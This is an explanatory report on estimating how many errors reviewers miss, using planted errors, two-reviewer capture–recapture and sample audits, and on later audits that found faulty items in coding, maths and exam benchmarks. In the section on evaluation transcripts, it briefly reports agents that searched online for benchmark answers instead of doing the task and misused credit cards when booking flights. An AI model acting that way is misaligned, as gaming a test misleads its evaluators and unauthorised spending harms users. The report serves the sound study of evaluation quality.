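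The evidence for giving reviewers different roles comes mostly from software specifications, not machine-written prose, and the results are mixed. Roles also make the work harder to organise. If the reviewer who looks up claims misses a wrong number, the other reviewers might not check it. Because each person is looking for something different, low agreement between them is expected and doesn't measure how well they did.

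### Paying people to find new failures

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2015) turned the search for unforeseen errors into a game. Software classified web pages, for example by whether they contained hate speech. Crowdworkers looked for pages it would misclassify, and they earned more if it had been confident in its mistake. They found more errors than standard ways of sampling the software's output did, and many more of the confident ones. The errors they found also seemed to come from whole areas that the software had missed, not just isolated oddities.

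Money alone probably doesn't explain this, since financial incentives made little difference to people answering the Moses questions or checking carbon dioxide figures. *Beat the Machine* also changed the task. A person who has to find a failure can guess where the software is weak and test those guesses, while a reviewer has to take the next item in the queue.

A team could use the method before the main review starts by asking ten people to find trial reports that the model summarises badly, and paying them for each confirmed failure of a new kind. If someone finds that the model confuses the drugs whenever a trial compares two of them, the team can add that check to its instruction sheet. The number of failures doesn't give an error rate, because people chose difficult reports. The payments need clear rules, because people will repeat one successful trick if every failure earns the same,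 and some will report errors that aren't there if nobody confirms the failures.

### Reading whole evaluation transcripts

When researchers test an AI agent, they often see only whether it completed the task. The transcript records the agent's messages, the tools it used and what those tools returned. The score can be wrong because the agent found the answers on the internet instead of solving the problem, or because it failed when a tool was broken. Nobody can list all such events beforehand, so someone has to read some transcripts without knowing what they will contain.

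Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 tests of agents and used a language model to help inspect the logs. They found, for example, that agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of doing the task, and had misused credit cards when booking flights. This is good evidence that transcripts contain problems that scores don't show. It doesn't show how many problems the inspection missed, because nobody knows the total. When several strong models disagree with an answer key, that is also a useful clue that the key is wrong.

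Reviewers rarely have time to read everything. At 250 words a minute, a 30,000-word transcript takes two hours to read, and 100 of them take 200 hours. A team can instead read a small random sample in full and use a model to search the rest for whatever they find. Reading the random sample can uncover problems the model would miss, because the model can only flag what someone has asked it about or what it recognises as odd. Readers should also write down what they noticed before they see the score or the model's comments, for the same reason that annotators should label before they see a suggestion.

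### False alarms and low agreement

All of these methods produce some false alarms, a problem radiologists have long faced. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that many incidental findings require no action, but reporting them can cause worry and unnecessary treatment. Leaving one out of the report can harm the patient and lead to a lawsuit. The consequences are usually less serious for a dataset, where a false alarm mainly wastes the time of whoever follows it up.

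None of the experiments with planted errors described here gives a usable false-alarm rate, so a team has to measure its own. Suppose reviewers of 1,000 summaries enter 80 comments under "other problem", 20 of which identify real errors, and a colleague needs five minutes to check each comment. Checking all 80 takes nearly seven hours, or 20 minutes per real error. That is a lot of time to spend on finding misplaced commas, but not much if one of the errors reveals that the model has been confusing two drugs in every tenth summary.

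Open comments also make agreement between reviewers look poor. The human reviewers of *Nature* papers, for instance, hardly overlapped in their criticisms. Two reviewers can each find a different real error in the same summary, and a project that drops every comment made by only one reviewer would lose both. It is better to have a second person check each comment against the source without knowing how many reviewers made it.

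Once that person has confirmed a new kind of error, the team should also look for it in the summaries it has already accepted. If one reviewer noticed the wrong drug while checking patient numbers, the others may have missed the same kind of mistake.

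## Measuring how many errors reviewers miss

When a reviewer finds a new kind of error, the team learns that it has been missing some errors, but not how many. To estimate the number, it can add known errors to the material and count how many the reviewers catch, have two people review the same items and compare their findings, or recheck a random sample of the items that passed.

### Planting known errors

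Suppose a team puts one error into each of 40 trial summaries and mixes them into a batch of 1,000. The reviewers don't know which summaries the team has altered. They catch 18 of the 40 planted errors and also find 27 real ones, which a colleague confirms. Their catch rate on planted errors is 18 out of 40, or 45%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, those 27 are 45% of all the real errors. With *S* planted errors, *s* of them caught, and *r* real errors found, the estimated number of real errors is

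$$N = \frac{r}{s/S} = \frac{27}{0.45} = 60$$

so the reviewers missed about 33.

With only 40 planted errors, the catch rate is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 60%. Dividing the 27 real errors the reviewers found by each end of that interval gives an estimated total of 45 to 88, which means they missed 18 to 61. The same reviewers could have found 23 or 31 on another day, and allowing for that widens the estimated total to about 39 to 93. The team would need to plant about 95 errors to estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points.

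The estimate also depends on whether the planted errors have the same mix of types as the real ones. Suppose the 40 planted errors were 20 wrong numbers, of which reviewers caught 14, and 20 omissions, of which they caught 4. If the 27 real errors they found were 15 wrong numbers and 12 omissions, the separate estimates are about 21 wrong numbers (15 divided by 70%) and 60 omissions (12 divided by 20%). The total is then 81 errors, compared with 60 when the two types are pooled (27 divided by 45%). Catch rates also differed by error type in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), where AI reviewers working in a fresh session caught 48% of planted factual errors but only 19% of planted gaps in functionality.

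The team also has to decide what counts as catching an error, because a reviewer can reject a summary with a planted error for some other reason. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had 12 language models review code that describes computer chips. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty modules as faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Reviewers should therefore point to the error. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) asks human participants to do this. Each altered text contains one error that the researchers have checked by hand, and participants first locate it and then identify its type.

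Even so, someone has to judge whether a comment like "check the patient numbers" matches the planted error. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested the judges as well as the reviewers. The judges were language models, and some of the errors on their list were shams that nobody had planted. They recognised 3,362 of 3,384 comments written to describe a planted error and wrongly gave credit for 26 of 2,256 shams. If *p* is the share of planted errors that the judges credit, *v* the share of true matches they recognise, and *w* the share of shams they credit, the corrected catch rate is

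$$d = \frac{p-w}{v-w}$$

If a judge accepts every true match but also 10% of false ones, a real catch rate of 39% would appear to be 45%. Correcting for this in the worked case raises the estimated number of real errors from 60 to 69.

After the review, the team must remove every planted error, including those that reviewers missed. The provenance record is a good place to mark the planted errors, provided reviewers can't see that field.

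### Comparing two independent reviewers

A team can also estimate the total without planting anything. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 confirmed errors in a batch, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. B caught 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B catches 60% of all errors, B's 24 finds are 60% of the total:

$$N = \frac{a \times b}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of errors that the two reviewers found, and *m* is the number that both found. Together they found 36 different errors, which leaves about four that neither found. This method is called capture–recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish in a first catch and counting the marked ones in a second.

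Even if all the assumptions hold, the number of errors that both reviewers missed, estimated at four, could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15. Someone also has to confirm the flags before the calculation, because false alarms inflate the estimated total. If six of A's 30 finds and four of B's 24 were false alarms that the other reviewer didn't share, the correct estimate of the total would be 24 × 20 / 18, or about 27.

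The main assumption is that B is equally likely to catch an error whether or not A caught it. This can fail even if A and B never speak to each other, because some errors are easier to catch than others. Suppose there are 80 errors, and each reviewer catches 80% of the 40 easy ones and 20% of the 40 hard ones. Each finds 40, and they share about 27, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 59 errors, which implies that six escaped both reviewers, when 27 actually did. Errors that neither reviewer can catch do not affect the estimate, so it would be the same whether the batch contained none or 20 wrong drug names that both reviewers think are correct.

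Farrag's data can be used to test the formula because the true number of errors is known. The study planted nine errors in each of 47 software design documents (141 of each of three kinds) and wrote an invented conversation in which a developer and a model agreed on the design. The first kind of error was visible in the document, such as a list of twelve events described as ten. The second removed a decision recorded in the conversation, and the third contradicted one, for example by setting a timeout of five minutes when the developer had asked for 60 seconds. Two kinds of review then checked the document without the conversation: three pooled reviews by a single AI reviewer, and a report from Google's five-stage review tool. Both ran on Anthropic's Opus. The estimates in the table apply the formula to the published counts.

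| Planted error | Single reviewer | Five-stage tool | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the document | 131 | 112 | 112 | 131 | 141 |
| Decision left out | 98 | 76 | 67 | 111 | 141 |
| Conflict with the conversation | 1 | 2 | 0 | none | 141 |

The formula estimates that both reviews missed about four omissions, but they missed 34. It gives no estimate for the conflicts, because it would require dividing by zero, and both reviews missed 138 of them. The conflicts are an extreme case, since Farrag kept only those that someone reading only the document couldn't detect.

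A fresh session of the same model caught 98.3% of the conflicts when it also received the conversation, compared with 0.2% without it, and 94.8% of the omissions, compared with 62.4%. Adding more reviewers without the conversation would not have solved the problem. Similarly, two reviewers who check trial summaries without the trial report may agree closely and still miss every wrong number that looks plausible.

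Reviewers from different backgrounds, or different models, miss fewer of the same errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Findings from two sessions with the same model overlapped by 52.2%, compared with 37–46% for different models. One review by each of two models found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the model that had written the texts. But using two models was not significantly better than two reviews by the stronger outside model, so some of the gain may come from having a better reviewer.

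Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had models from three families read 110 faulty programs. After twenty readings per program, 57 faults remained that no model had flagged, though the models had flagged 36% of the correct programs in the same readings. Two model raters later judged that in 44 of the 57 cases, the specification did not settle what the program should do. If the raters were right, the reviewers again lacked information as much as skill.

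The formula can also overestimate the number of errors if reviewers look for different things. Suppose a batch contains 25 wrong numbers and 25 omissions. Reviewer A catches 20 of the wrong numbers and 5 of the omissions, reviewer B catches 5 of the wrong numbers and 20 of the omissions, and 4 errors of each kind are caught by both. The formula gives 25 × 25 / 8, or about 78 errors, although there are only 50. It is therefore unsuitable for comparing reviewers who were given different roles. For the same reason, it may be unsuitable when one reviewer is a person and the other is a model. In *PROBE* (2026), AI coding agents found at most 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers of software projects had fixed, although most of the agents' findings were real bugs. The agents tended to find local faults such as wrong arithmetic, while people more often fixed incomplete handling of input.

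### Auditing the accepted items

The most direct method is to take a random sample of accepted items and check them again. If a share *x* of the accepted items is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all correct is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *x* is about 3/*n*. A team that finds no errors in *n* items can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below

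$$\frac{3}{n}$$

When an auditor checks *n* items and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 300 items therefore puts the rate below 1%, which still allows for almost 100 errors in a dataset of 10,000 items. With one error in the sample, the limit is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is 6.3/*n*.

An audit that does find errors can also be used to estimate the first reviewer's catch rate. The reviewer in the report's first example flagged 50 real errors in 1,000 answers and accepted 860. Suppose an auditor checks 200 of the 860 and finds that 12 are wrong. At that 6% rate, about 52 of the accepted answers are wrong, so the reviewer caught 50 of about 102 errors, or 49%. Given the size of the sample, her catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 62%.

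These calculations assume that the auditor never misses an error, but no evidence on reviewers supports that assumption. If the auditor catches a share *h* of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate for a clean sample becomes 3/(*n* × *h*). With a catch rate of 60%, 300 clean items show only that the error rate is below 1.7%. If the auditor always misses the same kind of error as the reviewer, *h* is zero for that kind, and the audit sets no limit on its rate.

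The auditor should not see the first reviewer's verdict or know that the items have already passed. Otherwise she may expect no errors and look less carefully. The team can mix in some rejected items so that errors are less rare in her batch, then leave those items out of the calculation. The sample must also be random, because finding no errors in three hundred summaries from the first week doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed when they were hurrying to meet a deadline.

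Finding no errors is even weaker evidence of a low error rate if the items aren't independent. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested an AI code-review system and found no errors in 178 of its claims about code. The 3/*n* rule puts the error rate below 1.7%. Kwon gives 2.1%, which corresponds to the upper end of a two-sided interval, but does not treat it as a limit on the true rate. That would require assuming that the claims are independent and that someone has fully judged them, and Kwon accepts neither assumption. The number of audits that must find no errors before a review can end also depends on how much harm the remaining errors would do.

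### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because they are small, deliberate changes to otherwise correct text. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 chip designs. Each design had one version with a real bug, from a language model's failed attempt at the task, and one with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. The 12 AI reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504.

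The catch rate was 98% for planted bugs and 94% for real ones, so a team that relied on the planted bugs would underestimate the number of missed bugs by a factor of three. Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to catch because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas a planted bug changes one visible symbol. The same explanation would apply to fluent errors in prose, although the experiment didn't test prose or human reviewers.

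Planted errors can also fit poorly with the text around them. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a language model put 1,164 contradictions into papers from AI conferences and asked people to rate 50 of them. The raters judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences and that 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Because they rated only 50, the share of all the contradictions that didn't fit could plausibly be between 22% and 48%.

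A reviewer may flag a planted error because the sentence doesn't follow from the one before it, without knowing what is wrong. Suppose that 14 of the 40 planted errors in the earlier example disrupted the text in this way and that the reviewers caught all 14. They then caught only 4 of the other 26, or 15%. If real errors are as hard to catch as those 26, the 27 real errors the reviewers found imply a total of about 175, not 60. This is the worst case, since reviewers won't catch every clumsy sentence, but it shows why a team should first have someone check that the planted errors read naturally.

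Teo and colleagues also tested four AI review systems on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a real error. All four did worse on these papers than on the planted contradictions. The best system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, but only 26% of the errors in withdrawn papers, even when a similar criticism counted as a match. This may be because the planted errors were easier to catch, but the withdrawn papers also came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the systems were built for machine-learning papers. Some withdrawal notes were too vague to match with a criticism.

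Farrag's documents show a similar pattern. The single AI reviewer caught 88.4% of the planted errors that were visible in the document, but only 4 of 11 errors that developers had later corrected in real designs. Eleven cases are too few to measure the gap, and the real errors may have been harder to catch.

Model-written errors can look natural and still not represent the range of errors people make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 164 of 196 model-written student programs for human work. They also rated the model's mistakes as more plausible than real students' mistakes, at 4.27 compared with 3.78 on average. But the model's mistakes were less varied. They were neat, recognisable misconceptions, while 28.3% of the real programs fell into a catch-all category. A test built from such errors would look realistic, but we would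 learn little from it about how often reviewers miss unusual mistakes.

Choosing difficult errors can also bias the catch rate downward. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had models insert errors that invalidated a paper's main claims, then filtered out trivial ones. The best of five models, GPT 5, found 39.1% of the remaining errors with ten guesses per paper. A catch rate on planted errors partly reflects the aims of whoever planted them, so rates from different sets of errors aren't comparable.

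For a team with its own reviewers, the best source of planted errors is probably the model's past mistakes. If an earlier audit found that the model confused patients who enrolled with patients who finished, the team can copy that mistake into other summaries. This makes both the errors and their wording natural. The sample still leans towards errors that are easy to find, because somebody has already found them.

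Both the altered and the unaltered items need checking before the test. In Mahmud's material, half of the apparent misses were six modules that had been labelled as faulty but worked correctly, and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. In Dong's, some of the items built to be free of errors contained real defects, which the AI auditor flagged. A team that counts such flags as false alarms records its own mistakes as reviewer errors.

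### Several errors in one document

Errors in the same document aren't independent pieces of evidence. A reviewer who is tired, unfamiliar with the topic or short of time when she reads one summary will probably miss several errors in it. Statisticians call this clustering, and it makes the real interval wider than the one calculated from the number of errors. If each document contains *k* planted errors and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a document are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then *n* errors carry only as much information as

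$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the team had put its 40 errors into four long reports, ten in each, and ρ were 0.2, they would be worth about 14. The interval for the catch rate would widen from 31–60% to about 23–69%, and the estimate of real errors from 45–88 to about 39–117. Putting one error in each document avoids the problem. It also keeps reviewers from becoming suspicious after finding the third error on a page.

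Kwon shows that a published result can lose statistical significance once clustering is taken into account. The study ran four versions of a code-review process three times on each of eight test cases. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treated as 24 independent runs, the difference is significant (*p* = 0.017), but the three runs on a case usually had the same outcome. When Kwon treated the eight cases as the units, *p* rose to 0.0625, and for another comparison it rose from 0.019 to 0.109, so neither difference remained significant. Kwon estimates that the study would have needed 12 to 25 cases, and that more runs on the same eight wouldn't have helped. The clusters here were repeated runs, but treating several errors in one document as independent causes the same problem.

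A team can calculate a confidence interval that accounts for errors clustering within documents by resampling whole documents instead of single errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did this with 357 errors in 30 scientific papers. They made three altered copies of each paper, with about four errors per copy to keep the number realistic. For one AI reviewer that caught 53.3% of the errors in astrophysics papers, the interval was ±9.1 points, compared with about ±7 if the errors had been independent. For another reviewer, the interval was narrower than it would be for independent errors, so clustering doesn't always reduce precision.

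### A hundred planted errors in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers, including two commercial tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about having reported all measures. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those that worked, which a careful reviewer would ask about.

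Litvak calls the systems' catches surprisingly uncorrelated because pooling them helped so much. But the systems also missed the same errors more often than they would have by chance. If the eleven systems on the leaderboard had missed errors independently, multiplying their miss rates implies that all of them would have missed far less than one error in 100, but they all missed seven. This overlap is expected, since some of the systems are versions of the same model and some errors are harder to catch. Anyone who assumed independence when estimating the remaining errors, however, would have concluded that there were none.

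Litvak did not measure false positives. The best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and the number of correct comments among the other 441 is unknown. The eleven systems together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper. An editor who spent one minute on each would need about six hours per paper, so few people could use the pooled review behind the figure of 93 as it stands. Zubeldia and colleagues did check unaltered copies of their papers and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems.

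The results also depend on how Litvak chose the errors. The models caught nearly all the errors in a first set, so Litvak made the errors harder to catch, partly by deleting text. The score of 71 therefore doesn't mean that AI reviewers catch 71% of the errors in real psychology papers. A language model judged which errors the models caught, and Litvak checked only some of the 100 errors by hand. The runs date from March to June 2026, so newer models may do better.

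None of this measures human reviewers, who may miss different errors. In some studies, people have also missed most of the planted errors. The experts who rated EduPanel's scores caught 44%, and the professionals in the experiment by Ma and colleagues caught about a third.

### Hidden test items in annotation work

Annotation projects have long used a simpler form of planted errors. They mix in items whose correct answers the team already knows, and stop using annotators who get too many wrong. Some of these items are attention checks, such as an instruction in the middle of a text to choose the third option. Passing one shows only that the annotator read the text. An item that misstates the number of patients in a trial tests whether the reviewer also opened the trial report.

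Hidden items measure a group's catch rate more reliably than one person's. Suppose each reviewer gets ten and must catch at least seven to pass. Someone with a true catch rate of 60% passes 38% of the time, and someone with a catch rate of 80% fails 12% of the time. Pooling the results of 20 reviewers gives 200 outcomes and a much more precise average. Hidden items also become less useful as reviewers learn to recognize them. If ordinary summaries go to three reviewers each and the hidden ones go to everybody, reviewers who compare notes can identify the hidden ones by how often they come up.

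Language models can now pass many of these tests. They easily follow an instruction to choose the third option, and the 12 models in Mahmud's experiment caught 98% of the planted bugs. A reviewer who pastes every item into a model could pass a test built from simple planted errors without reading anything. Some of these reviewers would still fail the harder items in Litvak's benchmark, especially the omissions, but people who do their own work might fail them too.

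A passed test is still useful in that situation, because it measures the catch rate of the reviewer's method, with or without a model. But a model may be worse at finding the real errors than the planted ones, as it was with the chip designs. Comparing two reviewers also becomes unreliable if both use the same model, because the formula's estimate of the remaining errors will be close to zero.

### Projected threat images at airports

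Airport security is probably the longest-running use of planted targets in routine work. Since the late 1990s, software called threat image projection has inserted pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. If the screener flags the bag, the software removes the picture and shows a message that the threat was fictional. If she lets the bag through, it shows a message that she missed one. The airport can then calculate a catch rate from ordinary shifts rather than a special test.

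Much of this would work for text. An annotation tool could place a summary with a deliberately added error among the real ones, tell the reviewer immediately whether she caught the error, and restore the correct version automatically. Unlike most of the feedback in the laboratory searches, these messages would remind the reviewer that errors occur.

Planted errors also change what the team is measuring. If 1% of summaries contain a real error and the team plants errors in another 4%, reviewers encounter five times as many errors as before and may look more carefully. The measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. Airports avoid this problem by never stopping, but their task is easier because a picture of a gun fits into almost any suitcase, whereas a wrong patient number has to fit the particular trial, and someone has to check that it really is wrong.

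## What later audits found in test sets and published papers

Planting errors to test the reviewers is possible only while a review is under way. Once a test set is published, auditors have to recheck the finished items. They usually recheck only some of them, and what the result means depends on how they choose those items.

### Choosing what to recheck

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions in a test set have a wrong reference answer. An auditor who checks 200 questions at random will find about ten wrong answers, or 5%, the same share as in the whole set.

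She can find more errors with the same amount of work by running strong models on the test and rechecking the questions where their answers differ from the reference. Suppose they differ on 200 questions, and the reference is wrong on 40 of those. She finds 40 errors instead of ten, but the 20% error rate applies only to the questions where the models disagreed with the reference. For the whole set, she knows only that at least 40 of the 1,000 answers, or 4%, are wrong.

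To estimate the overall rate, she also needs a random sample of the 800 questions she skipped. If *g* is the share of questions on which the models disagree with the reference, *e*₁ the error rate among those and *e*₀ the error rate among the rest, the overall rate is

$$e = g\,e_1 + (1-g)\,e_0$$

In the example this is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25%, or 5%. An audit of disagreements alone leaves *e*₀ unknown.

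Software can also check every item against a database, for instance to see whether each cited paper exists. This covers the whole collection but measures only the errors that a lookup can detect. It would miss a citation that misstates what a real paper says.

Disagreement is probably a weaker guide to errors when a model wrote the reference answers, because similar models may agree with a wrong answer, and the auditor will then never check that question.

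### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code, and its fix has to pass hidden tests that come from the developers' own fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of the tests rejected correct fixes, and some bug reports left out things that the tests required. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

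Progress on the 500 problems later slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault. It picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

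In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem description didn't ask for. In one case, the developers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the problem description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

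The first reviewers were looking for these kinds of fault, so a missing instruction doesn't explain why they missed them. The faults may be hard to see for anyone who knows the developers' fix, because a test that imports `get_annotation` looks reasonable once you have read code that defines it. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to imagine other correct fixes. The auditors could use a model's failed attempts to find suspicious problems.

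OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it audited, or 59.4%. Those 82 are 16.4% of the full set of 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If 10% of the unaudited problems also had faults, the overall rate would be about 24%. Even the minimum matters at the top of the ranking. If the 82 problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

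Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce parts of the problems or their reference fixes from memory. A problem can therefore be faulty even when models pass it, which is another reason an audit of failures can't give the overall rate of faulty problems.

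### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, mainly because OpenAI's checks had found less evidence that models had memorised the answers. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after auditing the tasks themselves. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task.

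The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. These percentages are of the full set this time, but people examined only the flagged tasks, so any faults in the other 445 would raise the total.

The estimate could also be too high. The engineers formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, which is good practice, but they reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged. "Not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of these tasks. Either the filter was very good or the engineers had become quick to find fault, and only a batch that included unflagged tasks could have shown which.

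The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests lenient enough to accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. An auditor who starts from failed attempts would tend to miss such tasks, because models pass them.

In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor reports auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That roughly fits OpenAI's figure, since a task with lenient tests is broken but still solvable. The contributor told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

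OpenAI blames the faulty tests on how the tasks were collected. A program took the tasks from the histories of software projects, where developers had written the tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. The tests were adequate for that purpose but not for judging other people's solutions.

### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. When Epoch AI first released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity or a fault in the answer key or checking script. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%.

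In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version came out in June with 135 problems changed and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of the models stayed similar.

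If the 7% and the 42% count the same kinds of error, the people who made the first estimate recognised about one in six of the errors found later. Someone who has to follow a specialist's argument for hours may well miss a small slip in the last step. The 42% includes only the errors that the second review found, so the true rate may be higher.

The low estimate also affected what Epoch AI concluded about models. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled 127 test runs and found that 57% of the problems in the first three tiers had been solved at least once by some model. Epoch AI guessed that more runs of the same models would never get past 70%, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models of the day.

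The corrected version shows errors in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%. That and the guessed limit of 70% add up to more than 100%, which leaves no room for the 20%. Models had solved 57% of the problems, which together with the 43% makes almost exactly 100%. This could be a coincidence, since a model can match the reference answer on a faulty problem, but many of the "unsolved" problems probably had reference answers that no correct solution could match.

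Scores on the new version also give a rough limit on the errors that remain. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model will hardly ever match a wrong one by chance. At most 13% of the new reference answers in the first three tiers and 12% in the fourth should therefore be wrong, unless the model makes the same mistakes. It might make some of them if reviewers took corrected answers from similar models.

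### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected very hard questions from experts in many subjects. A question went to review only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly. One to three people with graduate-level training then reviewed it, and an organiser or another expert had to approve it.

*Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching research literature, used its own agent and independent experts to recheck the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its main result, quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), was that 29% of the answers (±3.7 points) directly contradicted peer-reviewed literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that the literature supported about half of the answers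 and that the other 20% depended on interpretation.

One question asks how long a single-dose ampule stays usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour, and its explanation cites the right pharmacy standard. But FutureHouse and an independent expert read that standard to mean that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that ampules should be used immediately. A person wrote this error, but it looks just like one a model would make, with a plausible number and a real source that says something slightly different. FutureHouse thinks the confusion probably came from a slide that also misleads AI research tools, so a model that relies on the slide is marked correct.

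The original reviewers did not have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. Finding the passage on ampules in a technical standard and reading it closely would probably take longer, so a reviewer could approve the question and still follow the instructions correctly.

The requirement that models fail probably made things worse. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, so the question gets through. Let *q* be the share of submitted questions with a wrong reference and *m* the share of sound questions that the models fail. If models never happen to give the wrong reference answer, the share of wrong references among the questions that remain is

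$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,m}$$

If 5% of the references are wrong at the start and models fail half of the sound questions, about 10% of the remaining references are wrong. If the models fail only 10% of the sound questions, the share rises to 34%. Better models therefore leave reviewers with a higher share of wrong references, unless the submitted questions also get harder. The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI found so many faulty problems among those that o3 often failed.

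The exam's makers responded by running their own check of the biology, chemistry and health questions. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single expert's dissent counts as disagreement, and argued that counting a single dissent is close to FutureHouse's method. They also said such disagreement is normal in tests at this level, and that physicians often disagree on complex topics.

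This is a fair objection to calling all 29% of the answers wrong, because a dissenting expert can be mistaken. But the reviewers' instructions required an "objectively correct, univocal answer", and a question on which qualified people disagree fails that standard, whoever is right. Some of the disputes can be settled, such as whether the one-hour limit covers ampules, which depends on what the pharmacy standard says. But experts could argue indefinitely about whether oganesson, an element of which only five atoms have ever existed, counts as a noble gas.

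FutureHouse checked every question in its category, so its result needs no adjustment for how questions were selected. But the result is only weak evidence about the exam's mathematics or history questions.

### What "human-verified" leaves open

| Test set | Items people rechecked | Found faulty | What follows for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16% faulty |
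| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, which a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34%, plus any faults in the unflagged tasks |
| FrontierMath | Problems flagged in an AI-assisted review | 147 of 350 | At least 42% had errors |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | All 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | About 93 | 29% contradicted in this category only |

People wrote most of this material. Developers wrote the code and tests, and experts wrote the mathematics problems and exam questions. The audits therefore don't measure how well reviewers catch a model's errors. Their rates are also a poor guide to easier texts such as trial summaries, because a reviewer who can easily compare 240 with 212 may be unable to check a tricky proof.

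The audits don't show what share of errors the original reviewers caught either, because nobody reports how many errors those reviewers removed. If reviewers fixed every error they caught, FrontierMath's 42% error rate could be what remained after they caught half the errors in a set that was 84% wrong, or a tenth of the errors in a set that was 47% wrong.

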